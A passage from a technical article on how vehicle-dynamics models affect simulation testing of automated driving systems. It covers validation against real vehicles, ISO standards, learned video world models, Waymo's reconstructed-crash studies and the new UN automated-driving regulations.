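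The margin is less reliable when the ADS makes an abrupt decision. It may brake in one model and swerve in the other because the measured gap differs by a few centimetres, and the two runs then have little in common. Osikowicz and colleagues also found no obvious feature, such as a particular road shape, that distinguished the scenarios sensitive to the update rate. A tester should therefore rerun a random sample of comfortable passes in the detailed model. If all 60 scenarios in a sample pass again, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of comfortable passes would fail in the detailed model.

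Finally, the choice depends on what the tester wants to know:

- To find failures to fix, the tester can search with a mixture of models and confirm each failure in the detailed one. Some missed failures are acceptable.
- To compare two versions of an ADS, the same model must run both. Its errors may partly cancel out, but not if one version drives much closer to the limit of grip.
- To estimate how often the ADS fails, the tester has to correct for the simple model's missed failures, even if they are rare.

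In the last case, suppose that a vehicle simulated with a simple model passes 9,800 of 10,000 scenarios and fails 200. If 2% of the passes are wrong, the simulation has missed 196 failures, and the true number of failures is almost twice the reported 200, assuming all 200 are genuine.

*Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling* (Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues at Waymo, 2024) combines two sizes of evaluation to find near-accidents in 44,911 recorded traffic situations and estimate their frequency. The larger evaluation used 32 simulated versions of a situation, and the smaller one used five. With the same amount of computing, a mixture of the two found 51% of the near-accidents, compared with 39% for larger evaluations alone.

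Both levels used the same kind of simulation, so this result is not evidence about simpler physics. The low-compute evaluations only helped to choose situations for the high-compute ones. The final rate came from the high-compute evaluations, each weighted to correct for the deliberate oversampling of dangerous situations. A tester can use a simple vehicle model in the same way, provided that every scenario keeps some chance of a detailed run. Weighting cannot recover failures in scenarios that the simple model rules out completely.

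## Checking simulated motion against real vehicles

Only measurements from a real vehicle can show which of two simulators is more accurate, since comparing the simulators with each other shows only where they differ. The measurements are weaker evidence if engineers also used them to build the model.

### Verification, calibration and validation

Verification checks that a program solves its equations correctly. For a point-mass model, an engineer can compare the simulated stopping distance with v²/(2μg), then halve the time step and see whether the answer changes. Kolk and colleagues verified their crash program by matching it to PC-Crash.

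Calibration adjusts uncertain parameters until the simulation fits measured data, as Sagmeister and colleagues did with the Monza lap. Validation compares the model's predictions with measurements not used in the fitting.

A model can pass the first two checks and fail the third. Suppose a real car's brakes respond after 0.3 s and then slow it at 8.8 m/s². An engineer, unaware of the delay, models the car as a point mass that brakes immediately and calibrates its deceleration on one stop from 20 m/s, which gives 7.0 m/s². The program solves its equation correctly and reproduces that stop exactly, but it gets stops from other speeds wrong.

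| Initial speed | Real stopping distance | Simulated stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 8.7 m | 7.2 m |
| 20 m/s (calibration) | 28.7 m | 28.7 m |
| 30 m/s | 60.0 m | 64.5 m |

If a pedestrian is standing 8 m ahead of a car travelling at 10 m/s, the simulated car stops with 0.8 m to spare, while the real one hits the pedestrian at 3.4 m/s. The model's low deceleration made up for its missing delay only at 20 m/s. If the model included a delay, stops from two speeds would be enough to calibrate the delay and the deceleration, and a stop from a third speed could then validate them.

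### A validation step by step

The engineer first chooses manoeuvres that cover the speeds, accelerations and surfaces of the planned scenario tests. *Diffusion-Residual Model Predictive Steering Control for Vehicle Stabilization* (2026), which tests a steering controller in simulation, lists seven standard manoeuvres with their settings. The table gives four of them.

| Manoeuvre | Settings | What it tests |
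|---|---|---|
| Steady circle | 50 m radius, accelerating from 18 to 90 km/h | Understeer up to the limit of grip |
| Step steer | 80 km/h, sudden steering input of about 4° | How quickly the car begins to turn |
| Double lane change | 80 km/h | Avoiding an obstacle |
| Braking in a bend | 100 km/h, 100 m radius, braking at 0.4 g | Braking and cornering together |

Braking in a bend at these settings requires 7.7 m/s² of cornering acceleration and 3.9 m/s² of braking. Their vector sum is 8.7 m/s², almost all the grip of the dry road in the braking example. None of the seven manoeuvres is an emergency stop on a straight road, so a tester would have to add one to validate the braking example.

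Next, the engineer drives the manoeuvres in the real car and records the commands and the motion. Each manoeuvre needs several runs because the wind, tyre temperature and surface vary. If three stops from the same speed take 28.0, 28.7 and 29.5 m, the engineer cannot use them to tell a perfect model from one that is 30 cm out.

The simulated car then receives the recorded commands at the recorded times. Its sensors must also be in the same places as those on the real car. In the hatchback's bend at 20 m/s, the centre of mass initially accelerates sideways at 4.6 m/s². An accelerometer half a metre ahead of the centre of mass would read 6.8 m/s², because the car has also begun to rotate. Comparing that reading with the simulated acceleration of the centre of mass would make a correct model look wrong.

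The engineer should set the tolerances before seeing the results, based on what the scenario tests need. If the scenario with the smallest margin passes by 2 m, a tolerance of 3 m on the stopping distance is too loose to show that the real vehicle would also pass.

Finally, the test result must account for uncertainty in the parameters. Suppose the braking example has a friction coefficient of 0.72 with a standard deviation (roughly, a typical error) of 0.03, and a brake delay of 0.3 s with a standard deviation of 0.05 s. With the central values, the ego vehicle stops 0.7 m short of the standing car and passes the test. If the tester repeats the run many times with values drawn at random from these distributions, the ego vehicle hits the standing car in about a third of the runs. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that testers may have to leave a verdict unresolved when plausible errors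 could reverse it.

A model with uncertain parameters can pass validation more easily, since a wide range of predictions is more likely to include the measured value. A match is stronger evidence if the engineer measured the friction between the tires and the road on the day of the test, because this narrows the range of predictions.

A successful validation applies only to the conditions that the measurements covered. *Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results* (2021) describes a single-track model valid for sideways accelerations of up to 3 m/s². In its example, the ego vehicle exceeds this limit when it changes lanes to avoid a car cutting in, so the result is no longer valid enough to use. A model with four separate wheels, valid up to 8 m/s², would be adequate.

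Checking each run against such a limit takes little computation, but the check uses acceleration from the model whose validity is in doubt. A simulated peak of 2.9 m/s² could be 3.2 m/s² in a real car, so the limit needs a safety margin.

### The ISO standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has written standards for comparing simulations with vehicle tests, each covering one kind of manoeuvre. *Passenger cars* (ISO 19364, 2016) covers steady cornering. Engineers test the real car at least three times and compare its steering-wheel angle, sideslip angle (the slip angle of the whole car) and roll angle with the simulation at each level of sideways acceleration. They draw boundaries from the simulated curves and check whether the measurements fall inside. They may set the simulated road's friction to match the test track, but may not manipulate the input data to improve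 the match.

ISO notes that a car's moments of inertia do not affect steady cornering. A model with twice the correct yaw inertia could therefore pass a steady-cornering test and still respond far too slowly in a swerve.

Another *Passenger cars* standard from 2016, ISO 19365, uses a violent swerve to test electronic stability control, which typically brakes individual wheels to keep the car from spinning. A robot steers one way and then the other, following a sine wave at 0.7 Hz with a half-second pause at the second peak, and increases the steering angle from run to run. Engineers compare simulated and measured yaw rate and sideways acceleration at a few set moments, and also check in which run the stability control first intervenes. A simulation tool should pass the steady-cornering test before they try this one. ISO last confirmed the standard in 2023.

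The third standard, *Passenger cars* (2021), number 22140, covers the response to changes in steering, using five kinds of input that include a sudden step and a single sine wave. According to ISO's 2020 draft, engineers feed the measured steering and forward speed into the model, then compare the simulated yaw rate and sideways acceleration with the measured values. The draft lets the parties agree on different tolerances for different applications. ISO's *Heavy commercial vehicles and buses* (2019) covers steady cornering.

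All these standards test steering, so a model with the wrong brake delay could still meet them. They are also meant for validating a simulation tool that engineers will then use on variants of the tested car. ISO warns that each test covers only a small part of a car's handling.

Another method, ISO/TS 18571, rates how well two whole curves match on a scale from 0 to 1. *Physics-Informed Neural State-Space Modeling of Battery-Electric Vehicle Dynamics* (2026) explains that the rating combines four scores, one for whether the simulated curve stays within a corridor around the measured one and three that compare timing, size and slope. A simulation can get a good rating despite an error that matters to a particular test. Braking that starts 0.3 s too early may hardly affect the rating of a long recording, but in the wet braking example it lowers the impact speed from 10.7 to 7.5 m/s.

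### When the ADS reacts to the model

A comparison with recorded commands leaves out the feedback of a closed-loop test, so it can miss errors that matter once the ADS chooses the commands.

Suppose a lane-keeping controller steers the car back towards the centre of its lane at a speed proportional to its distance from the centre. In a simplified form, with y as that distance, the motion is:

ẏ(t) = −K y(t − T)

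The car settles in the centre only if K × T is less than π/2, where K is the strength of the correction and T is the total delay. With K = 4 per second, the delay must be shorter than 0.39 s.

Sensing and computing take 0.25 s in this example, and the real steering adds another 0.2 s. Without the steering delay, the simulated car settles, while the real car swings further from side to side each time. If the simulator instead replayed recorded steering commands, leaving out the delay would only make its response 0.2 s early, which might fall within the tolerance.

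A closed-loop match is not enough either, because a controller can hide errors in the vehicle model.

*Beyond the Plane* (2026), which adds the effects of three-dimensional roads to flat vehicle models, uses both open-loop and closed-loop tests. Most of its simulations are open-loop and use a point mass that follows the reference line perfectly, because a controller would add its own errors and make the results harder to interpret. The later comparison with real-world data includes a closed-loop run. The same order would suit ADS testing, because open-loop tests help to locate the model's errors, and closed-loop tests with the same software in the simulated and real cars then show whether those errors affect the driving.

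### What 235 studies measured

Lambertenghi and colleagues' survey, completed in October 2026, covers 235 studies of the reality gap. In 179 of them, researchers try to narrow the gap, and in 76 of those they also measure it. In the other 56, they only measure it.

Most of the work concerns what surrounds the vehicle and how its sensors register it. The realism of scenarios and road users is a target in 109 studies and perception in 105, while 37 target the ego vehicle's dynamics or actuators. Studies can have more than one target. The measurements they report follow a similar pattern:

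| What the studies report | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Sensor or perception accuracy | 107 |
| ADS behaviour or the path driven | 96 |
| Vehicle dynamics or actuation, such as acceleration and steering | 37 |
| Safety outcomes | 34 |

Among the 34 studies with safety outcomes, 26 report collision rates, but only eight report a pass/fail rate or how often the ADS disengages. Three of the 235 studies report all four types of measurement. These counts cover peer-reviewed papers published since 2018, so they exclude any validation that manufacturers keep private.

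Reporting several types of measurement does not by itself show how an error in one component affects the verdict. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe a causal chain in which a discrepancy may change the ADS's behaviour, which may then change the verdict. They argue that each link needs its own evidence. Sharper images, for instance, may not affect the driving, while a small timing error can reverse a verdict close to a braking threshold.

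Correcting one component can even make a test result wrong. Suppose the car in the calibration example is travelling at 20 m/s towards an obstacle 25 m ahead. The real car needs 28.7 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle, and so does the simulated car with its fitted deceleration of 7.0 m/s². An engineer then measures the car's true deceleration and corrects the value to 8.8 m/s². Because the model still omits the brake delay, the simulated car now stops in 22.7 m and passes a test that the real car fails.

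Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore call for paired runs, in which the same ADS faces corresponding scenarios in simulation and on a physical vehicle under the same pass/fail rule. They want researchers to report all four combinations of pass and fail, and to separate routine scenarios from those near the pass/fail threshold. This is the most useful proposal in the survey because it would measure false confidence and false alarms directly.

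### Repeating simulated failures on a physical vehicle

According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, Fremont and colleagues specified scenarios in simulation and then ran matching ones on a real vehicle. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco and colleagues compared a small physical car with its digital twin, a virtual copy of the car. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite this study as evidence that failures found in simulation may only partly carry over to the physical vehicle.

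Small cars make such tests cheaper and safer, but delays affect them more. With the same grip, a 1:10 car must drive at 6.3 m/s to stop in a tenth of the distance that a full-size car needs at 20 m/s. During a delay of 0.1 s, the small car travels 0.63 m, equivalent to 6.3 m at full size. The full-size car takes 0.32 s to travel that far. A computer that is fast enough for the full-size car may therefore be too slow for the small one.

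In the survey, the largest group of methods for narrowing the gap between simulation and reality (56 studies) combines simulation with real equipment such as vehicles, sensors or controllers. In the braking example, a full-size car would brake on a real wet track while its ADS received data about a virtual standing car. This tests real tyres and brake delays without risking a crash, but it does not test whether the car's sensors would detect a real obstacle.

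The number of repeated tests also limits what the tester can conclude. Suppose a tester repeats ten simulated failures on a track and six of them recur. With 95% confidence, the true share that would recur is between 26% and 88%. Repeating failures reveals only false alarms, so the tester must also repeat simulated passes to find failures the simulation missed. If 20 of them all pass on the track, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 14% of such passes are wrong, which is a weak guarantee for a system that should rarely fail.

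### Neural vehicle models and video world models

Some simulators predict vehicle motion with models trained on recorded data instead of calculating it from forces. A neural vehicle model can take the car's current state and the ADS's commands and predict the next state. It serves the same purpose as f in ẋ = f(x, u), so an ADS can drive it in a closed loop.

*Physics-Informed Neural State-Space Modeling of Battery-Electric Vehicle Dynamics* describes a model of this kind for automated parking. It predicts the car's forward speed, yaw rate and acceleration in two directions from recorded commands. The study used ISO/TS 18571 to rate these predictions against 16 field tests. The acceleration predictions scored lower than those for speed and yaw rate, but still reached the grade "Fair". Accelerations during parking are small, so measurement noise affects them more.

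The rated model was trained on all 16 manoeuvres, so the ratings show how well it reproduces its own training data, which is closer to calibration than validation. The study separately reports how well the method predicts manoeuvres left out of the training. But parking data contain little information about tyres near their grip limit, so even good predictions of those manoeuvres would not support using the model for an emergency stop on a wet road.

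A video world model generates images of what could happen next, typically from a first image and either a text description or a planned path. It need not contain an explicit mass, tyre or friction coefficient, and a tester may have to reconstruct the car's motion from the images.

If the model receives the ego vehicle's path as an input, it shows motion that another program has already determined. In a closed-loop test, that program must still calculate how far the car travels when the ADS brakes.

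### VehDyn

*VehDyn* (Wang, Du and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether 12 video world models generate physically realistic driving. The benchmark connects two simulators. CarSim calculates the car's motion 2,000 times per second, and CARLA draws the images.

Each clip shows a car braking hard or changing lanes to the left or right. The researchers combined these three manoeuvres with five vehicles, four friction coefficients from 0.50 to 0.85, four speeds from 20 to 108 km/h, 14 places and three heights of the sun. They recorded each of the 10,080 combinations ten times, which gave 100,800 five-second clips, and trained 11 of the 12 models on some of these clips.

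Wang and colleagues measure the motion in a generated video with a tracking program that estimates how the camera moved. The camera is fixed to the car, so its movement gives the car's position, speed and rotation, which they compare with CarSim's values.

Two of their measures directly assess the physics. One is the share of frames during the manoeuvre in which the car's acceleration stays within the friction circle, with an allowance of 0.5 m/s² for errors. The other is how often the response, such as the braking distance, changes in the right direction between paired clips that differ in only one condition, such as friction. Random guessing would score about 50% on this second measure.

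| Video source | Overall rank | Mean position error | Frames within the grip limit | Correct direction of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original clips | – | 0.5 m | 90.0% | 72.2% |
| DrivingWorld | 1 | 1.9 m | 68.5% | 70.8% |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 2 | 2.4 m | 59.1% | 64.6% |
| LTX-Video 2.5 | 3 | 1.7 m | 68.6% | 56.3% |
| CogVideoX 1.5 | 6 | 2.8 m | 73.8% | 58.2% |
| Epona | 11 | 5.8 m | 39.4% | 67.2% |

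The tracking program makes errors, so even the original clips don't get perfect scores, and their scores are the fairest standard for the models. Ten of the 12 models scored within 20% of the original clips on position, but none reached 92% of the original clips' combined score for dynamics.

CogVideoX stayed within the grip limit most often, but its cars responded to changed conditions only slightly better than chance. Epona often changed the motion in the right direction, but the motion required more grip than the road had.

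DrivingWorld ranked first, but it and Epona received the car's true position and orientation at each step, and two other driving models received the car's true path. This information already includes the effect of friction on stopping distance, so these models' good scores for the direction of change do not show that they have learned how friction works.

Cosmos 3 Nano received only the first image and a text description, so its score of 64.6% is more informative. The score may still overstate the model's performance, because the descriptions came from the original clips and could mention how the manoeuvre ended.

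Visual quality was a poor predictor of physical realism. DrivingWorld ranked only ninth when the researchers scored the same videos with two existing tests that focus mainly on visual quality. SkyReels-V2 ranked second on those tests but seventh for vehicle motion.

VehDyn has no measurements from a real car. It compares learned models with CarSim, a force-based model, so it cannot reveal CarSim's own errors. The clips also show a single car on straight roads without traffic interactions. VehDyn splits the clips into training and test sets by sequence, so a model may have trained on another recording of the same combination of conditions it was tested on. Its performance under new conditions could be worse.

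### Learned and force-based models compared

Learned models have a clear advantage in producing images, because nobody has to model every building and reflection by hand. A neural vehicle model can also learn effects that are hard to write as equations, such as a quirk in the brake actuator, if they appear in the data. It may not need separate measurements of the tyres or suspension.

Force-based models stay within known physical limits more reliably. A point mass with a friction circle never exceeds the available grip, whereas the best video model stayed within it in 73.8% of frames. A tester can also change the friction coefficient in a force-based model, for example from 0.9 to 0.5, and an engineer can trace a wrong stopping distance to a particular parameter. The cause of such an error is much harder to find in a neural network.

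The best video models are not yet accurate enough for the braking example. During emergency braking in VehDyn, DrivingWorld's forward speed had a typical error of 1.4 m/s, and Wan 2.2's was 9.1 m/s. The tracking program had an error of 0.9 m/s even on the original clips. Without a brake delay, the wet-road impact speed is 7.5 m/s, so Wan 2.2's error is larger than the speed the tester is trying to find.

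Video models are also slow. Generating a five-second clip took between 36 seconds and 36 minutes, depending on the model, while BeamNG can simulate a soft-body car several times faster than real time.

For now, it makes sense to calculate the car's motion with a force-based model and generate its camera images with a learned one. A neural vehicle model can replace the force-based one in a narrow task with plenty of recorded data, such as parking, if it also predicts manoeuvres that were not in its training data. Even then, closed-loop tests are necessary because, as Lambertenghi and colleagues warn, a learned simulator can match its recordings and still be wrong once the ADS departs from the recorded path.

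## Using simulated results to decide on deployment

A developer with a validated simulator still has to decide from thousands of separate test results whether the vehicle may drive on public roads. Simulation provides only part of the evidence, and how much it counts depends on what the developer did before and after the simulated runs.

### One requirement from simulation to the road

Suppose the ADS must avoid hitting a slower car that cuts in ahead of it. Some cars cut in too close for anyone to stop, so the requirement needs a limit. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, sets the limit at what a car could avoid by braking at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.35 s. If the other car is slower by Δv, the ADS must avoid a collision whenever the gap is larger than

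0.35 Δv + Δv² / (2 × 6)

For a speed difference of 10 m/s, this is 11.8 m. (The regulation adds further conditions, such as how long the other car's sideways movement was visible.)

The tester then turns the requirement into simulation runs. In *Simulation Verification & Validation*, a report for a UK test programme, Zhang distinguishes four levels of scenario. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a slower car cuts in". An abstract scenario puts the same content into a formal structure. A logical scenario gives each quantity a range, and a concrete scenario gives each quantity a single value.

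In this example, the ego vehicle drives at 20 m/s. The speed difference ranges from 2 to 10 m/s in steps of 1 m/s, the gap ranges from 5 to 30 m in steps of 1 m, and the friction coefficient takes five values from 0.5 to 0.9. This makes 1,170 concrete scenarios, and the requirement applies to 1,075 of them. Combining these with three slopes and three lane-change times would raise the total to 10,530, so testers with many parameters usually search the ranges instead of running every combination.

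A point mass is a reasonable vehicle model to start with, because the ego vehicle brakes in a straight line. The table shows how often the ADS fails the requirement even if it commands full braking at the moment the other car enters the lane.

| Vehicle model | Collisions in the 1,075 required scenarios |
|---|---|
| Point mass with instant brakes | 0 |
| Point mass with a 0.3 s brake delay | 4 |
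| The same delay, and brakes that always put 73% of their force on the front axle | 10 |

With instant brakes, the ADS fully meets the requirement. Adding the brake delay causes four more collisions, all on the wettest road, where the tyres can supply only 4.9 m/s² of deceleration but the requirement assumes 6 m/s². To avoid them, the ADS would have to steer or drive more slowly in the rain, but a developer who used the simplest model would not know this.

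Zhang recommends checking that each run reproduced the intended scenario before looking at the pass/fail result. If the simulated car cuts in at 14 m instead of 12 m, a pass doesn't show whether the automated vehicle can handle the harder 12 m case.

The tester then repeats the failures and the close calls with a more detailed model. With the 0.3 s delay, 91 of the 1,170 scenarios are within 2 m of the gap at which a collision becomes unavoidable. The detailed model is most important for these scenarios and for a random sample of the comfortable passes.

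Only a few scenarios reach the test track, where a soft dummy car can cut in front of the real vehicle. These should include scenarios that the vehicle passed in simulation as well as ones it failed. *Correlation of Software-in-the-Loop Simulation with Physical Testing for Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes how Volvo Cars compares its in-house simulator, CSPAS, with track runs of a representative subset of scenarios. The method also synchronises the track runs, because two physical runs never have exactly the same timing.

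Road tests come last. Nobody should stage a dangerous cut-in among ordinary traffic, so road tests are more useful for checking whether the simulated scenario ranges match real driving. If drivers on the planned routes often cut in with a gap of 4 m, the smallest simulated gap was too large.

### Matching manoeuvres to vehicle models with ISO 11010

In the cut-in example, the tester chose the vehicle model by judgement. ISO 11010 offers a more systematic method. According to BSI, the British standards body, the standard divides a vehicle model into classes and each class into types, which correspond to common modelling methods. It also groups driving manoeuvres into clusters. A table links manoeuvres to the model classes and types, so a tester can look up what the model should contain for a given manoeuvre.

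For the cut-in, a tester could use such a table to specify a model with a brake delay, a tyre grip limit and a simple suspension. This is more precise than asking for a "high-fidelity" model.

The standard leaves the final requirements to the user, unless another regulation sets them. Its recommendations are for performance tests, and users can adapt them to tests of a driving function. ASAM's *Automotive Industry Insights* cites ISO 11010 on how closely test models must match reality, at a minimum. It also notes that teams using simulation tools for safety-critical decisions have to specify what each tool is for and show that it meets that specification.

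A lookup by manoeuvre is less reliable in closed-loop tests because the ADS chooses the manoeuvre. It may brake for a car that cuts in at 15 m and swerve for one that cuts in at 12 m. The tester should therefore check afterwards what the ego vehicle did and repeat the run if that manoeuvre needs a better model. The lookup also does not account for how close the result is to the pass/fail threshold.

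### Software, hardware and vehicle in the loop

Between pure simulation and the test track, developers replace simulated parts with real ones. Lambertenghi and colleagues define the usual stages.

| Stage | What is real | What is simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Model-in-the-loop | Nothing; even the driving logic is a model | The vehicle and its surroundings |
| Software-in-the-loop | The ADS software | The vehicle and its surroundings |
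| Hardware-in-the-loop | Some physical hardware, such as the control computer | The inputs or surroundings of that hardware |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | A physical vehicle | Some or all of its surroundings |

Each real part used in a test removes one source of modelling error. A software-in-the-loop test of the cut-in needs a model of the brake delay because it has no physical brake. A hardware-in-the-loop test with the car's own computer includes the real computing time. If that computer is 0.1 s slower than the one in the office, the gap shrinks by another metre at a speed difference of 10 m/s. The brake delay must still be modelled unless the test also includes the physical brake system. A vehicle-in-the-loop test uses a real car, so the tyres and brakes need no model.

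Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that these labels do not fully specify which parts are real. For example, one hardware-in-the-loop test may include a brake unit while another includes only a computer. They suggest describing a test by six parts instead: the scenario, the other road users, perception, localisation, actuation (which includes the vehicle's dynamics) and the control computer. They also do not assume that a test with more physical parts provides stronger evidence. A real computer that receives unrealistic sensor data can still produce a misleading result.

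### Replacing human drivers in reconstructed crashes

The cut-in programme uses scenarios that a tester invented. Another approach is to reconstruct real crashes and simulate what the ADS would have done in the driver's place. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) does this for Waymo's ADS, using fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, part of the area where the company ran its driverless taxis.

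They identified all 107 fatal crashes in the city from 2008 to 2017 and obtained usable records for 91. They then excluded vehicles unlike Waymo's, roads with speed limits above 45 mph and places without a suitable map, which left 72 crashes. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the vehicles' movements without knowing who would use the results or why.

The ADS replaced one driver at a time. In 52 simulations it replaced the initiator, the road user whose unexpected action started the crash, and in 39 it replaced the responder, who had to react.

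Replacing the original driver with the ADS gives a fair test only if the timing is right. If the original driver was speeding and the ADS keeps to the limit, the ADS arrives at the junction later and may miss the other car by luck. Scanlon and colleagues therefore shifted the ADS's starting point so that the two vehicles would still collide if neither reacted. They started each run well before the other vehicle came within sensor range. The other vehicle never tried to avoid the crash, which made most tests harder than reality.

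| Role of the ADS | Simulations | Avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 (82%) | 4 (10%) | 3 (8%) |

In all three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the ADS's car from behind. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) reported that the ADS had avoided or mitigated 100% of the other crashes. With these three included, the figure is 88 of 91, or 97%.

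The ADS's perfect score as initiator shows that it follows basic rules that some drivers fatally broke, but these simulations hardly test its emergency skills. Thirteen of them were based on crashes in which a driver ran a red light at a junction, and the ADS avoided the crash by stopping. Others were based on crashes in which a driver drifted out of their lane.

The vehicle model also had little influence on most of the results. Scanlon and colleagues defined an urgent manoeuvre as braking harder than 0.5 g or turning faster than 8.3° per second. The ADS needed no urgent manoeuvre in its 52 initiator runs or in 20 of the 32 crashes it avoided as responder. Small errors in tyre grip or brake delay would probably not reverse those 72 results. They could matter in the 12 crashes that the ADS avoided with an urgent manoeuvre and in the four that it only made less severe. Scanlon and colleagues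 acknowledge that the ADS avoided some junction crashes by small margins. Every crash with a recorded road condition happened on a dry road, so the study provides no evidence about rain.

### How the study calculated severity

For crashes between vehicles, Scanlon and colleagues calculated delta-v with an adapted version of Kudlich and Slibar's impulse model. They then used injury curves to estimate the risk of serious injury from delta-v and the main direction of the force. For pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, they estimated the risk from the impact speed and orientation. They defined the severity of a crash as the highest risk to anyone involved. They gave the ADS's car the same mass and yaw inertia as the car it replaced, so that only the driving differed.

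The table shows the four crashes that became less severe. In each, another vehicle turned left across the path of the ADS's car.

| Other vehicle | Impact speed, human driver | Impact speed, ADS | Serious injury risk, human driver | Serious injury risk, ADS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorcycle | 19.2 m/s | 15.6 m/s | 48% | 37% |
| Car | 22.8 m/s | 13.0 m/s | 29% | 12% |
| Car | 17.4 m/s | 5.8 m/s | 11% | 0.7% |
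| Car | 18.8 m/s | 10.7 m/s | 29% | 13% |

In the second and fourth rows, the odds of serious injury fall by a factor of about three. In Kolk and colleagues' sliding impacts, the average delta-v error was enough to change the odds by a factor of 2.6. An error of that size in only one of the two crashes being compared could hide most of a real benefit or account for most of an apparent one. An error common to both would matter less. Only four results depend on this calculation, so such errors do not undermine the study's main finding.

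The ADS ran each case five times, and the study reports the worst outcome. No case was a crash in some runs and a near miss in others. But all five runs used the same reconstruction and the same average sensor performance, so their agreement does not show whether errors in the police records or an unusually poor view of the other car would change the outcome. The simulations also left out most of the surrounding traffic.

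### The question of which driver to compare

The sample includes only drivers who crashed, not people who faced similar dangers and braked in time, so an attentive human might also have avoided many of these crashes. The 82% figure therefore does not mean that the ADS would prevent 82% of the crashes that an ordinary driver would have in the same situations.

A follow-up Waymo study, *Collision avoidance effectiveness*, addresses this with a better comparison. It reran the responder crashes, excluding rear-end ones, with both the ADS and NIEON, a model of a human driver who is not impaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. Both simulations use the ADS's driving up to the start of the conflict, so the comparison isolates how well each one reacts in the emergency. Waymo reported that the ADS avoided more crashes than the model.

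This is a much more demanding test than a comparison with drivers who crashed, but it removes the advantage that mattered most in the 2021 study, because a driver who approaches a junction more slowly may never need to react to an emergency. The two studies therefore measure different things, although both rely on the same reconstructed crashes.

Neither covers crashes that an ADS might cause through mistakes specific to automated driving. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge this, and Waymo looks for such crashes with other methods, including hazard analysis and large-scale simulated driving.

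### The UN rules

Regulators also do not accept simulation alone. The UN's multi-pillar approach combines virtual tests, track tests, real-world tests, an audit of the manufacturer and monitoring after deployment. Like the cut-in programme, it uses fewer scenarios at each stage from virtual to real-world tests.

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted two sets of rules with the same technical content for automated driving systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a manufacturer must show through simulation, track tests and real-world trials that its system poses no unreasonable risk. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. Virtual testing tools must meet credibility criteria.

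The two sets have different legal force. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 dates from 24 June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), which reproduces the forum's session reports, lists the US, China, Japan, the UK and the EU among the parties that voted for it. It does not apply automatically in any of them. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each party has to start its own process to adopt some or all of it, or give written notice of why it can't.

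The other set, UN Regulation No. 185, governs the approval of vehicles in countries that recognise each other's approvals. It was still a draft in early December 2026. In a legal notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted at the end of January 2027.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), a Japanese delegate told the forum that both sets rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, in-service monitoring and a safety case than on fixed pass/fail tests. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough for the market. A simulated result is one piece of evidence in that argument.

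### The credibility assessment

A credibility assessment asks whether a simulation deserves the weight that the safety case gives it. UN guidelines that preceded the new rules divide credibility into five properties:

- Capability is what the simulation can represent. A model without a friction coefficient cannot support a claim about wet roads.
- Accuracy is how closely it reproduces measurements.
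- Correctness is whether its code and data are sound.
- Usability concerns the training and procedures of the people who run it.
- Fitness for purpose is whether it suits this ADS and the conditions in which it will drive.

A late amendment to the global rules requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain, GlobalAutoRegs reports. Manufacturers could use this documentation to state, for instance, that a vehicle model is valid only up to a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s². Assessors can also run their own confirmatory tests. Under a European Commission proposal to explain that part of the rules, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, any virtual confirmatory tests should stay within the toolchain's scope and capability.

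The details are still developing. The UN working group's October 2026 plans, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, include further work on credibility and testing. In the same month, the UK pointed out that the new regulation contains some requirements without a matching assessment, and vice versa. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the world federation for motoring and motorsport, calls the rules a beginning and not a "definitive validation" of the technology.

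### The EU, the US and Britain

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets binding EU rules for fully automated vehicles that drive in a predefined area, on a predefined route or in a car park. It includes criteria for assessing a manufacturer's results from virtual toolchains. It defines unreasonable risk as an overall risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations.

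That regulation is still in force, with an amendment from March 2026. According to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026), the amendment removes the limit on how many vehicles with automated valet parking a manufacturer can have approved. Automated valet parking is also the easiest case for vehicle physics, because a kinematic model is valid at very low speeds.

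The US voted for the global regulation but had not made it part of its national safety standards by autumn 2026. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance. It opened a public consultation on 31 July 2026 that will run for at least a year, and the possible chapters include the safety case and advanced testing methods. NHTSA has also asked for approval to renew its incident-reporting requirements for automated vehicles for three years, in a simpler form. A US developer's simulation evidence therefore faces less federal scrutiny before deployment than an EU developer's, and federal oversight depends more on what happens after deployment.

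In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes the careful and competent human driver the benchmark for safety. Britain also helped to lead the UN work and, with the European Commission, has proposed allowing virtual tests as an optional alternative to physical ones in other UN vehicle regulations. GlobalAutoRegs lists the unresolved issues, which include levels of credibility, the qualifications of the authorities, and how to handle uncertainty and safety margins. The last may be the hardest, because a simulated stop 20 cm short of an obstacle might not count as a pass, even though a physical one would.

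### From "passed in simulation" to "safe enough to deploy"

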